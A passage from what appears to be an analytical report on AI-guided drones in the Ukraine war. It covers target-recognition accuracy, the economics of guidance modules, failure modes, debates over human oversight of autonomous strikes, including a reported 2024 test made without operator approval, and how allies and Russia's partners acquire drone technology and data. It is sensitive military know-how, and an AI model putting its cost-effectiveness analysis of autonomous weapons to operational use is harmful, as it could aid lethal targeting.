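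Avengers also analyses video as it arrives in DELTA. In 2024 it found about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By August 2026 it was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detecting 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry.

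The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Ukrainian sources describe it in different ways. Digital State, a government website, applies it to vehicles and equipment and says the software recognises them in as little as 2.2 seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* describes it as "70% accuracy for unique units". The ministry's version is a measure of recall, the share of real targets that the software finds. "Accuracy" might instead mean precision, the share of the software's alerts that are right, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

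Suppose a drone films 1,000 patches of ground and ten of them contain a military vehicle. Software with 70 per cent recall finds seven. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990 empty patches, it raises about ten false alarms, so only seven of its 17 alerts are real. An analyst can dismiss the false alarms in a few seconds, but a drone that attacked whatever its software flagged would be wrong more often than right, and might hit civilian cars. The 1 per cent is an assumption, as the ministry's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Knowing that rate would help far more than the 70 per cent figure in judging whether a drone could safely choose its own targets.

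In 2025 people still did most of the work of classifying the camera footage. The software ranked the live streams so analysts watched the busy ones first. Computing power was limited, so the team saved its most demanding analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage. A small drone has far less computing power than DELTA.

### Fitting a model onto a cheap drone

Most attack drones fly only once, so makers have little reason to install an expensive computer. In an interview for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an analyst said that a one-way drone does not need a huge, sophisticated model. The model does need to be fast, because although a human analyst can wait 2.2 seconds for an alert, a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers almost 50 metres in that time.

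Developers train small models for narrow jobs. Avengers found that several specialised models, each for footage from a particular kind of drone, analysed video more accurately than one comprehensive model. A manufacturer can ask for frames that match its own camera and usual flying height, then train on those alone. Narrow models are also quicker to retrain. But a model trained for one camera, height and season is less robust when any of them changes.

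Autonomous functions differ in how much combat footage they need. Terminal guidance needs little, because the pilot has already chosen the object and the software only has to follow it. The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes. Even target recognition can start from public material. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on open-source data, and CSIS reports that the software recognises infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks and locks on to them from a kilometre away.

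The ministry, by contrast, argues that private companies could hardly build a dataset as large and as good as Avengers. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much the extra data improves a drone. The data should help most with hard cases that are rarer in public images, such as camouflaged vehicles in poor video. Testing the same model trained with and without the Avengers frames would measure the improvement, but the ministry's announcement includes no such comparison. Until someone publishes one, the claim that combat data gives Ukraine and its partners a large lead in onboard software is plausible but unproven.

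The best evidence on how fast new data reaches the front comes from sound recognition. Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their noise, needs about a week to record enough examples of a new drone type. The team then retrains the model and updates every station remotely. By comparison, new jammers took a month to reach Pokrovsk. Images vary more than engine noise because light, angle and background change, so a week is probably close to the best case for cameras.

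Autonomy can also reduce the feedback used to develop it. When jamming cuts the video, the pilot loses the record of the final seconds, which guidance developers most want to see. A drone that guides itself after losing its link sends back no video of what it hit. Unless another drone is watching, nobody learns whether the software followed the right object, so the data probably under-represents the failures developers could learn the most from.

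### What guidance costs and what it buys

The Fourth Law's module, which fits most common FPVs, costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies told the CSIS researcher that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some of those interviewed make or sell the equipment. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but that fits only the top of the old range. The midpoints, 15 and 75 per cent, differ by a factor of five.

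Figures for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module are less consistent. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that it hit the target in all ten trial launches, but that one brigade then reported a hit rate of about 50 per cent in its first 20 combat uses. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a hit rate of about 80 per cent in combat. Defence Matters reports the companies' claim of two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more money, and notes that nobody has published independent test data.

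These samples are too small to settle the question. Ten hits out of ten is consistent with a true hit rate as low as about 70 per cent, and ten out of 20 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The brigade's crews were also still learning. A cautious reading is that guidance lets average pilots hit at least three times as often as before, with a combat success rate between 50 and 80 per cent.

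The saving is clearest in the cost per arrival, which is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that reach their target. The table assumes a $500 drone and a $300 module. The module price is well above that of TFL-1 and closer to that of a commercial processor such as the Jetson Orin.

| Drone | Price | Share that arrive | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, average pilot | $500 | 15% | About $3,300 |
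| $300 module | $800 | 75% | About $1,070 |
| $300 module, lower success rate | $800 | 50% | $1,600 |
| $100 module | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| No module, highly skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |

The $300 module pays for itself if it raises an average pilot's arrival rate from 15 per cent to more than 24 per cent, and even TFL-1's disappointing combat result is well above that. The conclusion also holds for a cheaper drone. If an FPV costs $350, the middle of Just Security's price range, the first two costs in the table fall to about $2,300 and $870.

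Most of the benefit goes to ordinary crews, because highly skilled pilots gain much less. If the module brings every pilot to 75 per cent, the cost falls only from $1,250 to $1,070 for a highly skilled pilot, and a pilot who already hits half the time would have a slightly lower cost without it. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV by hand takes many hours of practice. This makes the drones easier for other armies to adopt, but it requires less skill from pilots and more from the engineers who keep the software up to date.

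A drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it. Guided drones usually reach the tank or trench, but operators speak of a "reasonable radius" and cannot count on hitting a vehicle's weakest point. If half of all arrivals destroy the target, the cost per target destroyed is twice the cost per arrival, with or without a module. A skilled pilot who keeps the link can aim better, so drones flown by hand may destroy the target more often when they arrive. At the table's prices, using the $300 module still costs less per target destroyed than having an average pilot fly by hand, unless guided arrivals destroy targets less than a third as often as hand-flown ones. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the module is cheaper only if guided arrivals destroy targets at least about 85 per cent as often. These figures exclude the cost of the crew, the reconnaissance drone that found the target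 and the explosives.

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPVs and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. A Reuters report from June 2026, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), still described drones as mostly flown by pilots. Both accounts can be right, because a pilot flies a guided drone until it locks on to a target. Neither shows whether at least half of the drones bought in 2025 had AI guidance.

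### Where the software fails

Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. CSIS lists these among the main obstacles to target recognition, but also finds that software can detect some deceptions that fool people. Both findings can be true if the software does well against decoys like those in its training data and poorly against new ones. An army can change its decoys cheaply, and the other side then has to collect new images and retrain its software.

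Another weakness is that fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared cameras, while radar and sound have their own limits. Digital State's claim that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light concerns analysis within DELTA and does not carry over to a cheap processor on a moving drone. Dense buildings in towns cause even more difficulty, including for good sensors and experienced operators.

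Training data also goes out of date. In the clearest case, Russian behaviour changed while the models used with fixed road cameras in 2022 stayed the same. Changing seasons, new paint and improvised armour have a similar but smaller effect. Fitting ZIR's software to a new drone model takes from several weeks to a month, so a recognition model that takes a week to retrain may take much longer to reach every drone that could use it.

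Swarming remains immature. CSIS reported only small-scale experiments in 2025, and developers were still testing coordinated swarms in April 2026, according to an Associated Press interview in Newsday (2026). The small groups of drones that already fight together mostly divide up a task set by a person. Drones that share what they see and change the plan as a group need to communicate with one another, which again gives the enemy signals to jam. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, thinks a network of coordinated smart weapons could arrive within three to five years.

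Developers also cannot fully explain why a model recognised one object and missed another. CSIS considers this a reason to treat full autonomy as high-risk. Tsvok told UNITED24 Media that explainable AI, which can justify its proposals, is essential. An explanation may help an analyst who has time to read it, but it is of little use in the last seconds before a drone strikes.

### What people still decide

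Ukrainian officials and most outside analysts say that a person decides whether to strike in a typical attack. Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, says the software detects a target and recommends an attack, and the operator decides. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person approves each important step. CSIS also found that humans firmly control engagement decisions.

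But a drone may still have 500 to 1,000 metres to fly after the decision, which takes about 22 to 45 seconds at 80 kilometres an hour. CSIS notes that the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into the area or a soldier tries to surrender. CSIS describes this stage as proceeding "without a human in the loop". A claim that people remain in control therefore usually means that a person chose the target.

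The rules on that choice are less settled than officials suggest. Ministry rules require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, but Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Among the most common uses of Avengers Labs' models, the ministry lists a system that enters an assigned area, detects a target itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not specify whether an operator has to approve the attack. If the system can attack without approval, it is an autonomous weapon as the term is used here.

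The 2024 test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy described would have crossed that line. By his account, the operators learned that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck only by flying other drones over the area afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the test as a one-off and adds "if true". If the test happened, the army's rules did not prevent an early trial, though one test would not show that the army ignores them.

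Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, rejects the official position, calling the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a machine that is faster and seems more authoritative. His objection is weakest where the software makes many mistakes, since an operator who rejects ten false alarms out of 17 is plainly doing useful work. It grows stronger as the software improves, because an operator who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row has less reason to examine the next one and may approve the rare mistake. Figures on how often operators overrule the software would be the best evidence of whether they exercise real judgement.

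Hoskins also accepts that a country fighting for its survival will use whatever it has. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, argues that the field needs clearer rules, and states have not agreed on a binding treaty.

Tsvok says the aim is effectiveness on the battlefield and "not about reaching 100% autonomy". The ministry's longer-term goal is a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Tsvok expects such systems to become faster than the people who supervise them, and asks how people are supposed to keep up with the proposals. Human supervision would then slow the system down, and competition with Russia would create pressure to remove it, even if Ukraine never aimed for full autonomy.

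## How allied states acquire Ukrainian methods and data

Ukraine's allies want its drones, the footage that trains the drones' guidance software, and the ability to modify a weapon every few weeks. They can get parts of this through five channels, but each omits something important.

| Channel | What moves | What mostly stays in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Trained models, sometimes labelled footage | The full archive and the newest video |
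| Joint production | Designs and manufacturing methods | The finished drones and the crews who use them |
| Foreign firms testing at the front | Engineers' knowledge, revised hardware and software | The soldiers' experience |
| Ukrainian instructors | Skill | The makers and buyers who keep changing the equipment |
| Exports | Hardware | The next version |

### Data access

In March 2026 Ukraine's cabinet adopted a resolution that allowed foreign partners to train AI models on battlefield data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Allies then had to negotiate their own terms. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts Ukraine's archive at more than two million hours of drone footage, growing by more than five terabytes a day.

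In April, Germany and Ukraine signed a memorandum on exchanging defence data, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls the country's first agreement of this kind with a partner (*Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange*). Germany learns how its weapons, including the PzH 2000 howitzer and the IRIS-T air defence system, perform when Ukrainian forces use them. German manufacturers therefore get some combat feedback without Germany being at war. The memorandum also covers data from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, describes this part as a "transfer" of data for developing AI models. If that wording is exact, German developers may have more freedom with the data than British ones.

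Britain gained access to the training platform itself, Avengers Labs, under an agreement that President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* creates no legal obligations, but it commits both countries to respect each other's sovereignty over data and to share results with other allies only by mutual agreement.

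A month later, on 25 September, the British Ministry of Defence asked for proposals from up to twelve British firms, which will train and test their own models inside a protected platform. Under the platform's usual limits, they cannot download the dataset, which holds only anonymised footage that Ukraine releases after a delay. Livingstone reports that the ministry particularly wants technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Proposals must serve both countries, and the ministry planned to choose the firms within weeks but named no contract value, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026).

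British companies join more than 30 Ukrainian defence companies on the Avengers Labs platform. Three products tested there are already in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. That is a modest number for companies so close to the war, so British ones will probably need time to turn access into weapons.

Britain shares its own technology as part of the exchange. It offers Ukraine access to its universities, researchers and companies, and has cleared the missile maker MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine can assemble SCALP cruise missiles. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* also describes pilot projects with three British start-ups. One uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard British bases. A defence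 source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data for decision support and target identification.

ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025) reported a June 2025 agreement on sharing front-line data. The invitation to British firms came fifteen months later. Ukraine may have shared some data in the meantime, since it had already shared combat-derived training data with allies.

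An American company offers Ukrainian footage on terms that look much looser. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia, added more than half a million hours of drone video from the war to its customer library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The firm says it has labelled aircraft, vehicles and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train models on the collection. The chief executive, Peter Kant, did not say where the footage came from, so it is unclear whether the Ukrainian state sold it, approved its release or had no part in the deal.

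Half a million hours of video, sampled at one frame a second, would come to 1.8 billion frames, compared with about 5 million annotated frames in the Avengers dataset. People could hardly have checked all of those 1.8 billion frames, so either software did most of the labelling or the labels cover only a small part of the video. The collection's size is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is.

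The two arrangements differ most in how much control Ukraine keeps. On Avengers Labs, Ukraine can decide which companies to admit, which footage they use and when their access ends. If Enabled Intelligence's customers receive copies, Ukraine cannot withdraw them, and a customer can train any model it likes. But the copies will become outdated, and the customer will depend on a private supplier for newer video. Looser access probably spreads a first working model faster, while the British arrangement is better suited to keeping a model current.

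The United States has no agreement with Ukraine like the British or German ones, according to DroneXL (2026). However, American firms work with Ukrainian data inside Ukraine. The software company Palantir helped Ukraine's defence ministry create the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training models to detect and intercept Russian drones, according to *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026).

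### Joint production

Ukraine launched the Build With Ukraine programme in October 2025 to support joint production abroad. Jacoby (2026) assessed its results in *Partnering with Ukraine*, drawing on some two dozen interviews with Ukrainian manufacturers, officials and diplomats. By mid-February 2026, companies and governments had announced dozens of possible deals, but only three had led to production abroad or were close to doing so.

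The most advanced partnership paired the German drone maker Quantum Systems with Ukraine's Frontline Robotics, and began making strike drones near Munich. The Ukrainian firm Ukrspecsystems was preparing to build its Octopus interceptor in Britain, and Fire Point, which makes long-range drones and missiles, was preparing to make rocket fuel in Denmark. Companies keep many smaller partnerships quiet because they fear Russian sabotage or want to avoid red tape.

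Germany has since expanded its plans with an aid package in April 2026 that included joint production of 5,000 AI-enabled strike drones, according to Euronews (2026). In May the German and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent on developing drones with ranges of up to 1,500 kilometres. Brave1 will pass grants to Ukrainian and German start-ups, and the first competition should open by the end of 2026, according to Großwald's *Pistorius Signs Brave Germany Framework in Kyiv with Fedorov*.

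Host countries learn to manufacture Ukrainian designs through these arrangements. Their armies gain much less, because the Munich factory sends all its drones to Ukraine and the factory in Denmark will do the same. Germany could keep some of the Munich drones for its own forces in a crisis, but it would also need trained crews and current designs.

Ukrainian manufacturing methods may be hard to transfer. Jacoby reports that Ukrainian makers go through four or five innovation cycles a year, which is why most assemble drones by hand. Western factories rely on production lines that are slow and expensive to retool. A German plant can probably build one model more cheaply than a Ukrainian workshop, but only if the model stays the same long enough.

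### Foreign firms that test at the front

Dozens of Western companies have taken small batches of equipment to Ukraine, tested them and gone home to make improvements. Many concluded that a single trip was nearly useless. A German entrepreneur told Jacoby that by the time his firm had an improved version, its Ukrainian competitors were "three steps ahead of us".

Even well-funded companies had products fail in Ukraine. The German start-up Helsing and the American company Anduril, which was worth $30 billion by early 2025, both had failures there, mainly because of Russian jamming. The Pentagon's Switchblade, an American drone that costs about $100,000, also failed because it was not built to withstand the jamming.

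Some American companies later succeeded. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's firms make interceptors, fixed-wing attack drones and FPVs that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) attributes such successes to developing and testing on the battlefield and designing for mass production. Unlike the earlier visitors, these firms appear to have kept returning to the same users with new versions.

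The head of a Ukrainian trade association estimated that more than 25 Western defence firms had some kind of operation in Ukraine by early 2026. Their engineers learn a great deal there, but those lessons reach their own countries' armies only if the armies buy the resulting products. RBC-Ukraine describes a British project that received Ukrainian help and for which the company Applied Intuition made more than 200 test flights. The Ministry of Defence then postponed the funding decision that further work depended on, because it was arguing with the Treasury over its investment plan. Drones at the front could go through more than one generation during a delay of several months.

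### Ukrainian instructors

Instructors can pass on tacit knowledge that allies cannot get from footage or factories. For most of the war Europeans trained Ukrainians, but Ukrainians now increasingly train Europeans. When Iran fired large numbers of Shahed drones at Gulf states in 2026, Zelensky sent advisers on drone warfare and, Jacoby reports, reached security agreements with the Saudi, Qatari and Emirati governments. The Pentagon also asked for Ukrainian help against Iranian drones after turning down an earlier offer.

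A NATO exercise in Estonia suggests how large the difference in skill can be. Ukrainian operators using DELTA put 17 armoured vehicles and two battalions out of action in about half a day, DroneXL reports. Exercises have umpires and no real explosions, so the result may exaggerate what the same crews would do in combat. But this one showed NATO officers a method they could not have learned by examining a drone.

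Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course on attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps offers courses of two to fifteen days. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 at over 30 centres. The American courses may be a good start, but they do not yet produce pilots as skilled or as numerous as Ukraine's.

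Ukraine needs its best crews at the front, which limits how many it can send abroad. The crews it does send can teach foreign crews to intercept Shaheds, but they cannot give a foreign government a way to find out which interceptors fail or to replace them within a month.

### Exports

Selling finished weapons has been the slowest channel. Martial law effectively bans exports of arms and military technology without special permission, and the commission that approves transfers did not meet between mid-2025 and February 2026. Legislation in autumn 2025 promised easier exports, but officials meant technology transfer to allied countries, not sales of ready-to-use drones. In April 2026, Jacoby found that Ukraine had still delivered little finished weaponry abroad.

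Ukrainians disagree about whether exports would weaken the army. Opponents believe that every drone sold abroad is one fewer for the front. Manufacturers answer that they have spare capacity and that larger production runs would lower prices for everyone. One manufacturer, Ukrainian Armor, finished its year's orders for mortar launchers in July 2025. This is evidence of spare factory capacity, but extra production could still compete with the army for scarce parts and workers.

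The United States has tested some Ukrainian drones through the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which offers more than $1 billion in contracts to the makers that do best in a series of competitions. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase with a fibre-optic drone that scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. In July 2026 Washington and Kyiv signed a statement of intent on exporting Ukrainian drones for American testing and eventually producing them together.

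A buyer gets a working drone through this channel soon after both governments agree, but not the means to keep it up to date.

### Eight barriers inside the US military

All these channels make Ukrainian methods and data easier to acquire, but absorbing them is slower. Steckler examines why through a case study of autonomous drones in the US military. He served as an Army aviation officer and interviewed people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He groups his findings into eight barriers, which often overlap.

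| Barrier | American example | Steckler's expectation in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection software on small devices performs about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Resists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one type of drone | Speeds up quickly |
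| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but some shortages persist |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and was ready for operations in 2019 | Faster, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Still complex, however urgent the need |
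| Oversight | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Commanders keep authority over the use of force |

His best-documented example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones. In Iraq from 2006, a task force that experimented freely with such pairings raised its mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to one of its commanders. From 2014 the Army adopted the pairing more widely, but with the Shadow, which suited it badly because it took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

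Like Ukrainian crews, American crews knew when their equipment was failing, but they had no channel for using that experience to change what the Army bought. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when equipment fails, "we simply stop using it," but an American unit that stopped using the Shadow had little effect on the programme.

Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades. Two officials involved blamed bureaucratic hurdles, including old contracting methods and a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise. Units also received the drones without new doctrine on how to fight with them.

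The US can buy quickly when the product is simple. LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from the Shahed, flew in combat less than a year after its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. That is fast by Pentagon standards, although Ukraine can now test and approve a new drone in as little as two weeks. It is still unclear whether American forces can revise LUCAS every few months or produce it in very large numbers.

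#### How war would change the barriers

Steckler concludes that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most but not all of the barriers. Fear of defeat would loosen budgets, shorten reviews and weaken resistance to new methods, as it did in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first dismissed both FPVs and fibre-optic drones. Machine parts and trained people take longer to obtain. Ukraine got its allies' agreement on F-16 fighters in May 2023, but the first aircraft arrived only in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

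This conclusion is a forecast drawn from historical parallels, and Steckler's interviews cannot measure how many months of delay each barrier causes. His own career may also have led him to overemphasize helicopters. Still, his conclusion fits the record of earlier innovations, in which fighting sped up learning but armies that already had pilots, factories and equipment benefited most. Smaller wars may not put enough pressure on armies to adapt quickly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military took years to write new doctrine and provide vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

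China is the supplier Washington would find hardest to replace. Chinese drones make up about 90 per cent of the American commercial market and more than 80 per cent of the world's. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, though many drones on an approved Pentagon list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer told Steckler that building without Chinese components was "literally 100 times more expensive", which would turn $300 of parts into $30,000. That is probably an exaggeration for most designs, but even a tenfold difference would make it hard to use drones as freely as Ukraine does. American labour also costs more, with a worker at one Ukrainian drone maker earning about $500 a month and a comparable American more than $5,000.

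Ukraine has spent years trying to do without Chinese parts and has not fully succeeded. An ally that buys Ukrainian designs may therefore also depend on Chinese parts, and could lose its supply in a war with China.

The usefulness of Ukrainian data also depends on where an army expects to fight. Half a million hours of Ukrainian video is about the size of the driving dataset collected by the robotaxi company Waymo. But Waymo records the streets where its cars will operate, whereas the Ukrainian footage shows Ukrainian fields and Russian equipment. It should help an army preparing to fight Russia in eastern Europe much more than one preparing for a war in the Pacific.

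### Denmark as a test of the theory

Denmark, with a population of about six million, moved faster than most larger allies. In 2024 it began reimbursing Ukraine's government for weapons bought from Ukrainian manufacturers that Danish officials had vetted. The first €50 million bought 18 howitzers, which the manufacturer completed in two months. Sweden, Norway, Canada and others then put money into the scheme, which spent nearly €2.3 billion in two years. In autumn 2025 Denmark passed a law that let Fire Point's rocket-fuel plant bypass environmental and building rules. Denmark also guarantees 70 per cent of qualifying Danish investments in Ukrainian defence firms.

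Adoption-capacity theory would predict some of this. Denmark is rich, and its defence companies are mostly small exporters of components, so it had no large domestic arms maker with reason to object. Britain, France and Germany have bigger defence industries and jobs to protect, and the Danish scheme appealed to them less.

The Danish case tests only half of the theory. Denmark changed how it spends money and regulates factories, and the weapons it paid for went to Ukraine. None of this required Danish soldiers to change their training or tactics, so the case is weak evidence about the organisational capital of the Danish armed forces. Denmark may also have acted quickly just because it was more eager than other countries to help. It gives a larger share of its national income in aid to Ukraine than any other EU country.

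If Denmark quickly trains more drone crews, gives more brigades their own drone units and shortens the time it takes to change a drone after a soldier complains, that would support the prediction that threatened armies in close contact with Ukraine absorb its methods first. Rapid progress in funding alone would not support it.

### Whether Ukraine's lessons apply elsewhere

Some people in the Western arms industry doubt that there is much to learn from Ukraine. In March 2026 Armin Papperger, head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, compared Ukraine's drone development to playing with Lego and said that housewives made the parts on 3D printers in their kitchens. "This is not innovation," he told the Atlantic magazine (*Ukrainians chide German defense boss for jibes about 'Lego' drones*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same interview, he contrasted Ukrainian drones with the technology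 of Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and his own company (Brussels Signal, 2026).

A serious argument against copying Ukraine's methods is that a richer army with enough shells, aircraft and long-range missiles might defeat an enemy without millions of disposable drones, and would then gain little by reorganising itself around them. Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it lacked artillery shells, and it has never controlled the air over the front. Its own requests lend the argument some support. Zelensky has offered drone technology in exchange for American Patriot interceptors, because cheap drones cannot shoot down Russian ballistic missiles.

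Papperger heads a company that sells armoured vehicles and ammunition, so he has an interest in the question. Rheinmetall later said it had "the utmost respect" for the Ukrainian people. Alexander Kamyshin, an adviser to Zelensky, answered that Lego drones had burned more than 11,000 Russian tanks. Kamyshin also has an interest, and his figure does not show how many tanks a well-supplied artillery force would have destroyed. Der Spiegel, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Rheinmetall*, suggested that Papperger was deflecting from German manufacturers' own trouble in producing drones.

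Rich armies now face the same weapons as Ukraine. In autumn 2025 European countries responded to Russian drones worth $10,000 to $15,000 with fighter jets, in at least one case an F-35 that cost more than $80 million. Comparing the two prices overstates the cost per shot because the jet can be used again, but no country has enough fighters to intercept hundreds of drones a night this way. Iran then forced the United States and the Gulf states to deal with the same problem. The United States also decided to copy Iran's Shahed drone, which suggests that cheap drones are useful even to a country with plenty of expensive alternatives.

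The failures of Helsing and Anduril further weaken Papperger's case, since well-funded Western engineers did not produce a better drone on their first attempt. Countering small drones and adapting equipment to resist jamming are therefore likely to matter to almost any army. The mass use of FPVs against infantry probably depends more on Ukraine's circumstances, including a slow-moving front and a shortage of soldiers.

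Institutions may limit the transfer even where the need is clear. Jacoby questions how much of the Ukrainian system could work in a NATO country where a few giant companies dominate the industry and only the defence ministry can buy weapons. Germany will provide an early answer, because its armed forces planned an intensive study of DELTA for the second half of 2026. Another useful test would be to repeat the Estonian exercise with battalions that have trained with Ukrainian instructors for several months. If they still lost their vehicles in half a day, the problem would be more than unfamiliarity with drones.

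## How Russia's partners share what the war teaches

Britain and Germany have announced the terms on which they receive Ukrainian data. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China publish much less about what they exchange, so outsiders have to work it out from wreckage, intelligence and trade records. Kempkey and colleagues write that a knowledge-exchange network among the four countries is already operating. The evidence supports their claim well for hardware, partly for skills and hardly at all for AI.

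That evidence comes in three grades. Recovered parts are the strongest, because investigators can examine them and others can check the result, though a part in a wreck doesn't show who installed it or on what terms. Official statements come from governments, courts and intelligence services, most of which have a stake in the war. The third grade is inference from opportunity, such as concluding that someone who has worked in a drone factory could help build one at home.

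| Direction | What moved | Best evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran to Russia | Shahed drones, then the means to build them | Recovered parts | Very firm |
| Russia to Iran | Satellite navigation that resists jamming | Recovered parts | Fairly firm |
| Russia to Iran | Information for choosing targets | Official statements | Fairly firm in general, open for particular sites |
| Russia to Iran | Complete Russian-built drones | Unverified report of debris | Weak |
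| Russia to Iran | Jet-powered drones | Official statements | Evidence of a request only |
| North Korea to Russia | Factory workers and soldiers | Official statements | Firm on their presence, loose on numbers |
| Russia to North Korea | Skill in building and flying drones | Inference | Plausible |
| China to Russia | Engines, antennas and modems | Recovered parts | Very firm |
| Russia to China | Lessons from combat | Inference | Plausible |

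### From Iran to Russia

Russia received its first Shaheds from Iran in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck near Kupiansk on 13 September. The airframe already had a Russian name, Geran-2, painted on it, but the engine, satellite receiver, navigation unit and warhead were Iranian, according to CSIS. The engine was a copy of a German one. Iran gained wider access to the technology after a Chinese company became the German manufacturer's distributor and later bought the manufacturer, according to Vesti.az's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

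About two months after that first wreck, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran and settled a $1.75 billion deal to build the drone in Russia. The site was Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that Russia had founded in 2006 to attract Western companies. Those companies began to leave after the invasion, and Alabuga turned to drones. Its workers first assembled parts shipped from Iran, and Bondar notes that Iran also supplied technical expertise. A second factory, Kupol in Izhevsk, began making its own version in 2023. That year Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, found "major differences in the airframe construction" of captured Russian variants, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre.

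Russia therefore went from buying the drone to altering it in about a year. It had advantages that few other buyers have, including an aerospace industry, empty factory space and a war that used up every drone Russia made. Alabuga can now make more than 5,500 drones a month, according to the Russian-language site Командиры Провала, which summarises an October 2026 report by CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute.

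### What Russia changed after combat

Ukraine's jamming of satellite navigation prompted the clearest series of changes. The Geran's antenna has several elements that together cancel interference from different directions, and more elements can cancel more sources of jamming. The Iranian antenna had four elements, and by the end of 2025 some Gerans carried sixteen.

One of these changes, a new antenna for the Geran drone, appeared about eight months after the drone's worst month, May 2024. Ukraine shot down or diverted 97 per cent of Gerans that month, up from 77 per cent in February. An apparent Russian technical report, which a Ukrainian analyst shared on Telegram, blamed a flaw in the antenna and recommended a new layout. By January 2025 Gerans were flying with an antenna of that type, and the next versions came faster, in March and June.

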